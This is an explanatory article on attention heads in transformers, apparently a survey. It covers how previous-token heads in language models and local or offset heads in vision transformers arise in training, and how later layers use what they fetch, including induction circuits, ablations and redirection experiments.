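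Heads need the causal mask if their attention scores rise across positions until the mask cuts them off. Heads can attend at a fixed offset, and to one side only, without a mask. Translation encoders and small diffusion models have no causal mask but still have heads at −1 and +1, and the offset local heads of vision transformers also read from a single side. Removing the mask from a trained GPT-2 would break its early previous-token heads, but a similar model trained without a mask from the start could still form previous-token heads by using its positional embeddings directly.

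## Why does training produce these heads?

Every head starts with random weights, so it has to learn its pattern during training. The same pressure could produce both kinds of head, since nearby items are informative and a rule that depends only on position is easy to learn. Or the pressures could be separate, with local-neighbourhood heads arising because images change smoothly from one patch to the next, and previous-token heads because word order carries meaning and many language models have to predict the next token.

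### Too little data for the size of the model

Raghu and colleagues found early local heads in models trained on JFT-300M, which has roughly 300 million images. When they trained their two largest models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images), the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and both models were much less accurate. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned local heads from ImageNet alone and performed about as well as it did when trained on JFT-300M. Whether local heads form therefore seems to depend on the amount of data relative to the size of the model.

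Raghu and colleagues suggest that early use of local information is important for good performance. Their evidence is a correlation across three models, and the two datasets differ in labels as well as size. The larger models may not need all 300 million images. A model trained on only 3 per cent of JFT-300M, or about 9 million images, produces vectors in its lower layers that are very similar to those from a model trained on the full dataset. That comparison covers whole layers, though, not the attention distances of single heads.

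### The same images with different augmentation

*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (May 2026) keeps the data fixed and changes how a model trains on it. The researchers trained a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which each have 50,000 to 100,000 training images. The model has 2.4 million parameters, eight layers of eight heads and an 8 × 8 grid of patches.

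Their baseline protocol only crops and flips the images at random. The modern protocol adds three things:

- stronger changes to the images, using a set of distortions called AutoAugment on the two CIFAR datasets and colour changes on Tiny-ImageNet;
- CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image over another and mixes their labels in proportion to area;
- label smoothing, which makes the target labels slightly less certain.

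The study gives distances as a share of the grid's diagonal. Converted to patches, the most local head's attention distance on CIFAR-100 was 3.1 under the baseline protocol and 0.08 under the modern one, compared with 4.1 for evenly spread attention. The change was smaller on CIFAR-10 (from 3.1 to 2.0) and Tiny-ImageNet (from 3.0 to 2.4). Entropy also fell. The lowest value on CIFAR-100 dropped from 0.551 to 0.047, on a scale from 0 (all the weight on one patch) to 1 (an even spread).

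The researchers then trained a model on CIFAR-100 with every combination of the three additions.

| Other additions | Most local head, without CutMix | Most local head, with CutMix | Accuracy without CutMix | Accuracy with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 patches | 0.2 patches | 48.5% | 55.1% |
| AutoAugment | 2.5 | 0.1 | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 3.1 | 0.2 | 49.2% | 55.1% |
| Both | 2.1 | 0.1 | 55.6% | 63.4% |

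CutMix has by far the largest effect on distance. The study concludes that AutoAugment has no independent effect, but without CutMix, AutoAugment shortens the smallest distance by 20 to 33 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so this smaller difference could be due to chance.

These very local heads are not visual counterparts of previous-token heads. Any patch other than the query's own is at least one patch away, so a head with an average distance of 0.08 must put at least 92 per cent of its patch attention on its own patch. The study describes this strict local head as attending to a few adjacent patches, which is inconsistent with its own measurements. In all four CutMix runs, the most local head puts at least three quarters of its patch attention on its own patch. The other first-layer heads are also fairly local under the modern protocol, and some might be offset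 local heads, but the study has no directional maps to check this.

The researchers attribute these heads to CutMix, which they say forces the model to classify from part of an image, so early layers have to extract useful information from small areas. CutMix also makes distant patches less reliable, because they are more likely than nearby ones to come from another picture. If a 4 × 4 square is pasted into the middle of an 8 × 8 grid of patches, 14 per cent of adjacent pairs are split between the two pictures, compared with 38 per cent of all pairs. This would favour attention to nearby patches over distant ones, and most of all to the patch a head is attending from, since that always comes from the same picture. The study does not test this second explanation, but it fits the result.

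The 2026 study shows that local attention does not require hundreds of millions of images. It also weakens the link between locality and accuracy, because AutoAugment and CutMix each raise accuracy by almost the same amount on their own, but only CutMix produces a very local head. More data and CutMix might both work by making it harder to memorise training images from their overall appearance. This is a guess, since neither study measured memorisation.

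*ConViT* reports a third result that fits both findings. It tracks attention distance as DeiT-S trains, an ordinary vision transformer whose recipe was designed for ImageNet alone. The distance fell in every layer during the first few epochs, then stayed low in the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones. DeiT-S has only 22 million parameters and its recipe includes CutMix, so either the model's size or the augmentation could explain why its attention became local. Training ViT-L/16 on ImageNet with and without CutMix would separate these explanations.

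### Text with its words shuffled

The placement of related words side by side in sentences does not seem to be the only reason heads attend to adjacent tokens, because the pattern persists when the training sentences are shuffled. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that another team had trained on shuffled sentences. For each head, they recorded the offset from each token to the token it gave the largest attention weight, over 100 sentences. Even in the first layer, heads in the shuffled model tended to attend most to adjacent tokens. The offsets were more evenly spread in a model trained without position embeddings.

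The shuffling preserved some of the original order. It moved whole words before the tokeniser split them, so the tokens *interpret* and *ability* stayed side by side in the right order. Neighbouring words can also stay together by chance. In a completely random shuffle of *n* words, the probability that two neighbours stay together in the same order is 1 in *n*, which is 20 per cent in a five-word sentence and 4 per cent in a 25-word sentence.

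To find out how much these remnants matter, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models with one head per layer on 100,000 sentences. When they shuffled the fragments as well, the position embeddings kept less information about order. When they replaced every token with a random draw from the whole corpus, the embeddings at different positions were no longer correlated. Position embeddings therefore become useful only if position predicts something about the tokens.

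This agrees with Mannes's experiment, in which reshuffling a vision transformer's patches at every training step left almost no trace of position in its vectors. In both text and images, a model needs training data in which neighbours are related. But the strictest controls measured embeddings in text and patch vectors in images, so they don't show directly that the local heads disappeared.

The shuffled RoBERTa also shows how much a model can do with only a little information about local order. It scored an average of 3.3 points below the original on GLUE, while the model without position embeddings scored 18.6 points below. The shuffled model did worse on tasks where word order matters. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the original scored 62.9 per cent, the shuffled model 55.7 and the model without position embeddings 52.7.

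### Do induction heads come first?

Language models might also develop previous-token heads because induction heads depend on their output. A previous-token head that appeared well before any induction head would need another use, such as supplying the last two words for an n-gram prediction.

In the proof by Cheng and colleagues, the previous-token head forms first, but only because they train the two layers in that order. Translation encoders are better evidence that induction is not the only reason these heads form. They develop heads that attend to the previous and next tokens, although translation rarely requires continuing a repeated passage.

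### Fixing seven heads out of eight

Researchers can also test how useful the pattern is by supplying it in advance. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020), Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns and left the eighth learnable. Three of the fixed heads put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it over the earlier words, the later words or the whole sentence, with more weight towards one end.

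The table compares these encoders with ordinary ones. Higher BLEU scores are better.

| Training sentences | Languages | All eight heads learned | Seven heads fixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Korean to English | 6.67 | 8.43 | +1.8 |
| 133,000 | English to Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | +1.2 |
| 133,000 | Vietnamese to English | 26.15 | 29.16 | +3.0 |
| 159,000 | German to English | 30.86 | 32.95 | +2.1 |
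| 2.9 million | English to German | 25.02 | 24.63 | −0.4 |
| 2.9 million | German to English | 30.99 | 30.61 | −0.4 |
| 11.5 million | English to German | 26.75 | 26.52 | −0.2 |
| 11.5 million | German to English | 34.10 | 33.50 | −0.6 |

The fixed patterns improve translation when there is little data and make it very slightly worse when there is more, though at 2.9 million sentences the differences are not statistically significant. The patterns themselves account for some of the translation quality, because an encoder with one learned head and no fixed ones scored lower in every case, reaching only 25.03 BLEU from Vietnamese to English, for example. Fixing the eighth head as well made hardly any difference to BLEU.

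Raganato and colleagues also switched off one pattern at a time in the trained models. Removing the previous-word heads lowered the score by 2.3 to 5.7 points and removing the next-word heads lowered it by 1.1 to 2.2, while removing the current-word heads barely changed it. Removing the broad pattern over earlier words lowered the score by 1.4 to 5.2 points, compared with less than 1 for its counterpart over later words. The broad pattern over earlier words still gives more weight to recent ones, and at the eleventh token it puts 36 per cent of its weight on the token two back.

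The encoder has no causal mask, so the mask cannot explain why the words on the left matter more. The decoder produces its translation from left to right, which may affect what it needs from the encoder. The researchers did not retrain the models after switching off a pattern, so the losses measure how much each model relied on it. A model trained without the pattern might have learned a substitute.

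### Starting heads as convolutions

ConViT lets training undo the pattern. It replaces the attention in the first ten of twelve layers with a weighted mix of two attention maps:

$$a_{ij} = (1-g)\,a^{\text{content}}_{ij} + g\,a^{\text{position}}_{ij}.$$

The first map comes from ordinary queries and keys. The second uses the squared-distance score, with each head aimed at a different cell of a filter, as in the convolution construction described earlier. Each head learns a gate *g*, which starts at about 0.73.

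The gate acts after the softmax because, when the researchers added the two scores inside it, the sharp positional scores overwhelmed the content scores. That version improved faster in the early epochs but ended up worse.

The researchers compared ConViT-S with DeiT-S on different fractions of ImageNet, adjusting the number of epochs so that each model processed the same total number of images.

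| Share of ImageNet | DeiT-S | ConViT-S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | +13.0 |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | +11.6 |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | +7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | +3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | +1.5 |

As in translation, the advantage shrinks as the data grow. ConViT-S is somewhat larger than DeiT-S and has nine heads per layer instead of six, so part of the gap could come from its size. A second comparison uses models with equal numbers of heads and parameters.

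| Version | All of ImageNet | 10% of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Positional map, random start, fixed gate | 81.6% | 54.6% |
| Positional map, random start, learned gate | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Positional map, convolutional start, fixed gate | 82.0% | 57.4% |
| Full ConViT | 82.2% | 59.7% |
| Convolutional start, attention frozen in ten layers | 78.6% | 54.3% |

When trained on a tenth of the data, ConViT gains 11.9 points over ordinary attention. A randomly initialised positional map already provides 6.8 of those points, so over half the benefit comes from making fixed offsets easy for heads to express, even without setting the offsets in advance. This may also explain why Cordonnier and colleagues found fixed-offset heads after training on only the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, since their networks used relative encodings, which make such offsets easy to express.

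The average gate value *g* across a layer's heads falls during training in all ten layers, almost to zero in layers 6 to 10. In layers 1 to 5, some heads keep a high *g* and continue to attend by position. Attention stays narrow in some of these heads and widens in others.

DeiT-S starts with broad attention and becomes more local during training, while ConViT starts local and becomes broader. Both end with short-range attention in some early layers and longer-range attention later, which is good evidence that training favours this arrangement and doesn't merely preserve the starting point. The match is loose, because ConViT's first layer moves strongly away from local attention, its second layer stays the most local, and the model as a whole remains more local than DeiT-S.

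*Peripheral Vision Transformer* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) builds in the same arrangement. It starts training with early layers that attend to nearby patches and late layers that attend almost evenly to all patches, because trained vision transformers tend to end up that way.

### A learned bias towards nearby patches

Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, add a bump centred on the query patch to each attention score:

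$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \alpha_i\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\delta_r^2}{2\sigma_{i,r}^2}-\frac{\delta_c^2}{2\sigma_{i,c}^2}\Big).$$

Here $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the row and column offsets. The model computes the height α and the two widths σ from the query, so each patch can have a different bias. With α = 3 and both widths equal to 1, the bias adds 3 to the score of the query's own patch, 1.8 to each of the four patches that share an edge with it, and 1.1 to each diagonal neighbour. The bump is symmetric horizontally and vertically, so it encourages strict and soft local heads but not offset ones.

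Their complete model also changes the readout, the step that turns the final vectors into a class prediction, so that the patch vectors receive a training signal. The researchers trained each version to classify ImageNet images, froze it, and trained a simple classifier to label regions of photographs in the ADE20K dataset.

| Version | Region labelling, small model | Region labelling, ViT-Base | ImageNet, small model | ImageNet, ViT-Base |
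|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 17.3 | 28.4 | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Local bias only | 19.0 | 30.3 | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| New readout only | 21.6 | 29.9 | 73.7% | 82.2% |
| Both | 23.5 | 32.6 | 73.9% | 82.3% |

The local bias therefore accounts for only part of the headline gains of 6.2 and 4.2 points in region labelling. On its own, the bias adds 1.7 points to the small model and 1.9 to ViT-Base. It adds slightly more, 1.9 and 2.8 points, on top of the new readout, probably because the bias in the last layer gets almost no training signal without that readout.

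These models were all trained with CutMix, so a built-in bias helps even when the training protocol already encourages local attention. The complete model also gained more on small datasets. With ViT-Base, accuracy rose by 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet. Hajimiri and colleagues do not separate the effects of the bias and the readout on CIFAR-100, so this only weakly supports the ConViT result.

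### One pressure or two?

The common explanation works well for locality in general. In both text and images, position information fades if training destroys the relation between neighbours. In translation and in ConViT, a ready-made positional pattern helps most when examples are scarce, as we would expect if the pattern is useful but takes data to learn. According to ConViT, how hard the pattern is to learn also depends on the positional encoding. Simple offset rules are easy to learn only if the model can express them easily.

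The evidence is much weaker for fixed offsets, which make a head resemble a previous-token head. Raghu and colleagues and the 2026 training study measured attention distance but not direction. In the heads that CutMix makes most local, each patch attends mainly to itself. The Gaussian bias has no direction either. ConViT does start with directional heads, but the published gate values do not show how many kept their original offset.

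Soft local heads could arise because images are smooth. When neighbouring patches are nearly alike, averaging them suppresses noise whichever side they come from, so smoothness does little to explain offset local heads, which read from one particular side. Offset heads are more useful where neighbours differ, as at the edge of an object, because the arrangement of patches then carries information. Previous-token heads are useful for a similar reason, since *New* differs from *York* but strongly affects what it means. On this view, offset local heads have more in common with previous-token heads than with soft local heads, but no training experiment has tested this.

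Training on text also pushes heads to favour one side, which training on images largely does not. Both protocols in the 2026 study flip training images at random, so left and right are equally informative on average. In the translation encoders, the previous word mattered more than the next in every language pair that Raganato and colleagues tested this way. Training a vision transformer without flips on images with a consistent direction, such as scanned text, would show whether a similar imbalance can develop in an image model.

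## What do later layers do with what these heads fetch?

A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, but the copy affects the model's output only if later layers use it. In language models, researchers have traced this information into later heads and altered it before it arrived. Claims about what offset local heads do in vision transformers rest mainly on an argument about geometry and a few experiments that don't isolate these heads.

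### Continuing a repeated sequence

The best-understood use is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Ferrando and colleagues date its discovery to 2021. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates it with the sequence A B C A B, where the model should predict C next because C followed B the first time.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
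|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark left by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | A |

A previous-token head first marks each position with the token before it. An induction head in a later layer then compares the current token with these marks. At position 5 the current token is B, and only position 3 is marked B, so the induction head attends to position 3, copies the token there, and raises the probability of C. This works for random tokens as well as for familiar phrases, because the head only has to match identical tokens.

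The two heads are linked through the later head's keys. Write $t_j$ for the vector of the token at position *j*, *P* for the previous-token head and *I* for the induction head. Among the terms in the induction head's score is

$$\frac{(t_i W_Q^{I})\cdot(t_{j-1}W_V^{P}W_O^{P}W_K^{I})}{\sqrt d}.$$

This term compares the current token at *i* with the token before position *j*. Training must fit the matrices together so that the term is large when the two tokens are the same. Ferrando and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head enters the key of another.

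*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) explains that an induction head has to choose a position by the token that comes before it. In a single layer, the key at C contains only C and its position, so a head that matched B with B would attend to the earlier B and copy B instead of C. Catruna and Radoi's small models fit this explanation. Their one-layer models scored close to zero on repeated random tokens throughout training, with or without a causal mask. The two- and three-layer models learned the task abruptly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 of 250,000 training steps.

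Ferrando and colleagues report that some induction heads respond to exact matches and also to related tokens, such as the same word in another language.

### Putting the mark on the wrong word

If induction heads rely on these marks, moving a mark should change what the model copies. An intervention on L4H11, the sharpest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, tests this. Given a prompt that leads it to repeat an earlier string, the model normally gives *turtle* a 99 per cent probability after *ninja*. The intervention doubles the head's output and changes its attention so that the mark *ninja* should land on *pirate* instead of *turtle*. The model then gives *pirate* 65 per cent and *turtle* 26 per cent.

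General damage to the network might make the model less sure of *turtle*, but it would be unlikely to make the model predict *pirate* instead. The later layers evidently treat the word that L4H11 has marked as if it had followed *ninja*, although *ninja* never came before it in the text.

However, the probabilities hardly change without the doubling, probably because the earlier, less precise previous-token heads still mark *turtle* correctly and L4H11 has to outweigh them. The experiment therefore shows that L4H11's output can control copying, but not that normal copying depends on this head alone. It also used only one prompt, and a doubled output may lie outside the range that later layers normally receive.

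### Removing the heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested a whole group of previous-token heads in two larger models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, on 2,000 sequences. Each sequence had a random pair A B in the middle and a second A at the end. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced the share of correct top predictions to zero. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had little effect.

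The intact models already did badly, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. Pythia predicted B correctly in 81 sequences (4.05 per cent) and OLMo in 20 (1.00 per cent). These successes depended on previous-token heads, but a test that the models usually pass would better measure how much they rely on those heads.

Other experiments test the second step of the circuit by removing the induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all of them from three models that had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling only a few heads can have a much smaller effect. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling the five strongest induction heads removed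 between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit that a model got from repetition. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads.

Large models evidently have many heads that can do the second step. The first step has spare capacity too, since Ferrando and colleagues report redundant connections between early previous-token heads and induction heads. So if disabling one previous-token head changes little, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

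How much the circuit contributes to ordinary language use depends on the measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. A function-vector head carries a compact summary of the task a prompt demonstrates, such as turning words into their opposites. The researchers gave each model ten examples of a task and then a new case. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

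Induction heads mattered more on a second measure, the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split. In its experiments, removing induction heads did more harm at later positions across a 4,096-token context. This makes sense because a longer text contains more earlier occurrences to copy from.

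Olsson and colleagues point out a flaw in the second measure. It is a difference between two losses, so it can rise when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction and leaves more errors for the context to correct. In their experiments, removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to improve the score. A more important problem for previous-token heads is that both measures test the circuit one step downstream. This matters because a previous-token head could also serve other heads or MLPs that don't depend on induction.

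One such case is off-by-one addition, in which a prompt gives examples whose answers are all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to continue the pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that removing the previous-token heads of Gemma-2 9B made the model revert almost completely to ordinary addition. The model cannot solve this task by copying an earlier answer, because the new sum has a different answer. A previous-token head at the 5 would read from the equals sign, where the model may already have computed the ordinary answer, 4. Later heads could then compare 4 with 5 and find the extra 1. This account of the steps is an inference, but the ablation shows that previous-token heads contribute to more than literal repetition.

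### Keeping left and right apart

Catruna and Radoi's small diffusion language models are a closer parallel to vision transformers because they have no causal mask. At a blank, an induction head has no current token to match, so it has to compare the blank's neighbours with the neighbours of tokens elsewhere.

Suppose the model has to fill the blank in *X _ Y*, and *X A Y* occurs elsewhere in the text. At both the blank and A, a previous-token head writes X and a next-token head writes Y. Catruna and Radoi split the induction heads' scores into contributions from each pair of components. In the heads they show, the largest contribution came when the same neighbour head supplied both the query and the key. So one induction head mainly compares the two positions' left neighbours, and another mainly compares their right neighbours.

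The researchers then tested conflicting evidence from the two sides. For the same blank, they supplied one passage containing *X A Q*, which matches only on the left, and another containing *J B Y*, which matches only on the right. In the models' predictions, A was between 1 and 1.4 times as likely as B, compared with about 8 to 16 times when both passages supported A. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

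The later heads thus preserve the direction from which information came, and they also combine information from both directions. With no matching neighbours around the blank, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by only 0.03 nats. The gain was 2.28 nats with one matching neighbour on each side and 4.29 nats with two on each side. Longer matches added almost nothing, so these models effectively use a five-token window centred on the blank.

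### Joining words and word pieces

Previous-token heads can also supply an MLP, which cannot read a neighbouring token by itself. At *security* in *social security*, a previous-token head can add the information that the preceding token was *social*. A neuron in the MLP can then detect the combination:

$$\max(0,\; c + p - 1),$$

where *c* is 1 if the current token is *security* and *p* is 1 if the previous token was *social*. The result is 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. If the text has *social* after *security* instead, neither condition holds at *social*, and at *security* only the first one does. The neuron therefore responds to the order of the words and not just to their presence.

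Real models contain neurons of roughly this kind. Ferrando and colleagues report that most early-layer neurons in the models studied respond to particular n-grams, usually many different ones. Small combinations of neurons can distinguish *social security* from other two-word phrases that contain only one of the words. Some neurons that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights respond only to the preceding token.

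One hypothesis is that early layers use n-gram neurons to reverse the tokeniser's splitting, combining the pieces of a long word or the two halves of a name into a single representation that later layers can use. Previous-token heads are a plausible source of the information these neurons need, since they help to join two-token names. But subword joiner heads could supply the same information within a word, so finding an n-gram neuron isn't enough to identify the head that feeds it.

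### An edge to the left of another edge

Walmer and colleagues rely on the same kind of test to argue that vision transformers need offset local heads to detect how features are arranged.

In the middle of a capital E, a patch with a vertical edge has a patch with a horizontal edge directly to its right. In the E's mirror image, the two patches are swapped. Suppose that every other patch nearby is blank and that a neuron at the patch with the horizontal edge computes $\max(0, h + v - 1)$, where *h* is 1 if the neuron's own patch has a horizontal edge and *v* is the amount of vertical edge that a head has fetched.

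| Head | *v* for the E | Neuron for the E | *v* for the mirror image | Neuron for the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset head reading from the left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric head, half its weight on each side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The offset head lets the neuron separate the two figures, making it a two-dimensional counterpart of the *social security* neuron. With the symmetric head, the neuron receives the same inputs in both cases, so no weights or threshold could separate them.

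However, this argument assumes that the head copies only the kind of edge. In a model with absolute embeddings, each patch's vector also contains its position. A symmetric head could copy "vertical edge, column 7" from one figure and "vertical edge, column 9" from the other, and an MLP at column 8 could compare the columns to work out which side the edge was on. This would probably be harder to learn, because the MLP would have to handle every column. But it is possible, so Walmer and colleagues go too far in calling offset heads "absolutely necessary".

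### Can the network do without them?

Walmer and colleagues report no experiment that disables these heads, and a pattern can appear in every model just because it is easy to learn. Attention patterns are also an unreliable guide to a head's importance. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two of its first-layer heads had equally concentrated attention, but disabling one had a large effect and disabling the other had almost none.

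Existing ablations give little support to the strong claim that vision transformers need these heads. When Li, Wang and colleagues disabled a head that reads from the patch above, the model's predictions barely changed. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* reports a broader test on a model with RoPE, in which the researchers removed the output of every attention head in block 2, 3 or 4, one block at a time. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than half a percentage point. Each removal included any offset local heads in that block, so the classifier did not depend heavily on the offset heads in any one block.

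Offset heads could still matter despite that test. Heads in other blocks may read in the same direction, and classifying ImageNet photographs may seldom require distinguishing an E from its mirror image. The rotary heads that help rebuild lost position information mattered much more in damaged models than in intact ones, so normal accuracy can hide a function that several components share. An ablation suited to Walmer and colleagues' claim would disable every head with a given offset at once, then test the model on figures that differ only in their arrangement.

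Even then, the measured importance of a head would depend on the layers after it. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) intervened on the MLPs that process the heads' output in video transformers, and the importance ranking of some heads within a block changed substantially. After the researchers removed important heads, further self-supervised training partly restored the model's ability to recognise actions and objects. The study did not examine local heads separately, but its results are a reason to test a head's effect on a specific later feature before any retraining.

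Building direction into attention tests whether direction is useful, not whether it is necessary. Walmer and colleagues suggest that vision transformers might benefit from this change, and the LookHere masks, which confine heads to fixed directions, did improve both classification and region labelling. Fuller and colleagues designed the masks partly because they think later layers come to rely on what a head's direction means. Their results are consistent with this idea, but they did not trace information from a head into a later layer.

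### Corners, curves and the left side of an object

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), come closest to showing what early spatial information becomes. They used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in every layer of three vision transformers and inspected 6,600 of these features by hand.

One feature in the first layer of the model trained on image labels detects L-shaped corners. It responds when a corner falls within one patch but not when the same corner is split between patches, so the model apparently cannot combine the parts at this stage. An offset local head could solve this kind of problem by moving information about one arm of the corner to the patch that contains the other.

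The researchers also traced how later features depend on earlier ones. In one circuit, colour-contrast features contribute to a line detector, line detectors contribute to a curve detector in the next layer, and lines and curves together produce a detector for the upper half of a round shape. InceptionV1, a convolutional network, has a similar progression. Its separate weights for each offset allow it to detect how the pieces of a curve fit together. A vision transformer could use offset heads to do the same when a curve crosses several patches.

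The circuits don't show that it does. To keep them small, Kim and colleagues averaged each feature over all the patches and followed the residual stream without modelling attention separately. The averages for the E and its mirror image could be identical, because both contain one vertical and one horizontal edge. The circuits also cannot show whether a line detector influenced the curve detector in its own patch through an MLP or in a neighbouring patch through a head. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures the roles of attention and MLPs only indirectly.

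The same problem affects another of their examples, a feature in the fourth layer that responds to the left side of an object. Its circuit includes features for absolute position in the picture, and Kim and colleagues conclude that these help the model understand the layout of objects. But the left side of an object can be anywhere in a picture. A more general detector would check for background on one side and the object on the other, as a pair of offset heads could. The absolute position features may help because photographers tend to centre their subjects, which usually puts an object's left side in the left half of the picture.

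In the model trained on labels, removing a circuit's selected features from one layer reduced the activity of its selected features in later layers by 54.5 per cent on average, compared with 35.6 per cent in random circuits. These experiments show that later features depend on earlier ones, but not which heads, if any, carry the information between patches.

### The composition-circuit hypothesis

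An informal proposal suggests that vision transformers contain "composition circuits", in which local heads act like the previous-token heads in language models. A local head first collects information from several directions around a patch. A second head, in a later layer, then moves the relevant features into the central patch, where an MLP can detect the combination. For example, green shapes and diagonal lines in several patches might together become evidence for a grasshopper.

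Nobody appears to have tested the proposal. Its evidence consists of attention maps, in which early heads attend to nearby patches and later heads, from about the ninth layer, attend more widely. The proposal does not identify a head that performs the second step. Late heads would also attend globally if they simply gathered evidence about the whole picture.

The proposed circuit resembles the joining of *social* and *security* more than it resembles induction, the continuation of A B C A B. An induction head needs the previous-token head's output to decide where to attend. A composition head would need the local head's output as content to combine, but the local head has already moved that content to the central patch, where an MLP could combine it without a second head.

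A visual counterpart of induction would use neighbouring patches to find a matching place elsewhere in the picture. BEiT is a plausible place to look for one because it learns by filling in hidden patches and, like the diffusion language models, can use both sides of a gap. On a tiled floor, for example, offset heads could record what lies to the left and right of a hidden tile. A later head could then find another tile with the same neighbours and copy its features. BEiT keeps offset local heads in its deeper layers, but whether any later head uses their output this way is an open question.

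### Redirecting an offset head

A natural equivalent of the L4H11 experiment in vision would be to redirect one offset local head and predict the change in a later feature. The experiment would need a feature that responds to an arrangement spanning two patches, such as the middle of the E, but not to its mirror image. It would also need a head that normally reads from the left and feeds that feature.

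A researcher would show the model the mirror image, in which the vertical edge lies to the right of the horizontal one, and make the left-reading head at the horizontal edge's patch read from the right. The head would then fetch the vertical edge and add it to the patch in the form that normally means "on the left". If later layers get direction from which head wrote the information, the feature for an ordinary E should respond even though the image is still mirrored. If they use position information inside the copied vector, the feature should stay largely inactive.

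Gradients can predict the size of the change before the experiment. If $o_i$ is the head's normal output at patch *i* and *f* is the activity of the later feature, then redirecting all the head's attention to patch *k* should change the feature by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_{o_i} f\cdot(x_kW_VW_O-o_i).$$

The approximation is most accurate for small changes, so the researcher would still have to run the altered model. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a related method, attribution patching, to rank the heads that contribute to spatial features in a model that processes images and text. For a feature connected with the relation "above", two versions of the method agreed on only one of the three highest-ranked heads. The lowest-ranked heads, examined as a control, attended to diffuse or irrelevant areas. The ranking can suggest candidates, but the disagreement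 is a good reason to confirm each one by redirecting it.

Redirecting the head towards a blank patch should not activate the feature, and neither should redirecting an unrelated head towards the vertical edge. Because several heads may read from the left, the researcher might have to redirect all of them together, or amplify one as in GPT-2. The later feature is better to measure than the predicted label, since the intervention changes only one of 196 patches.
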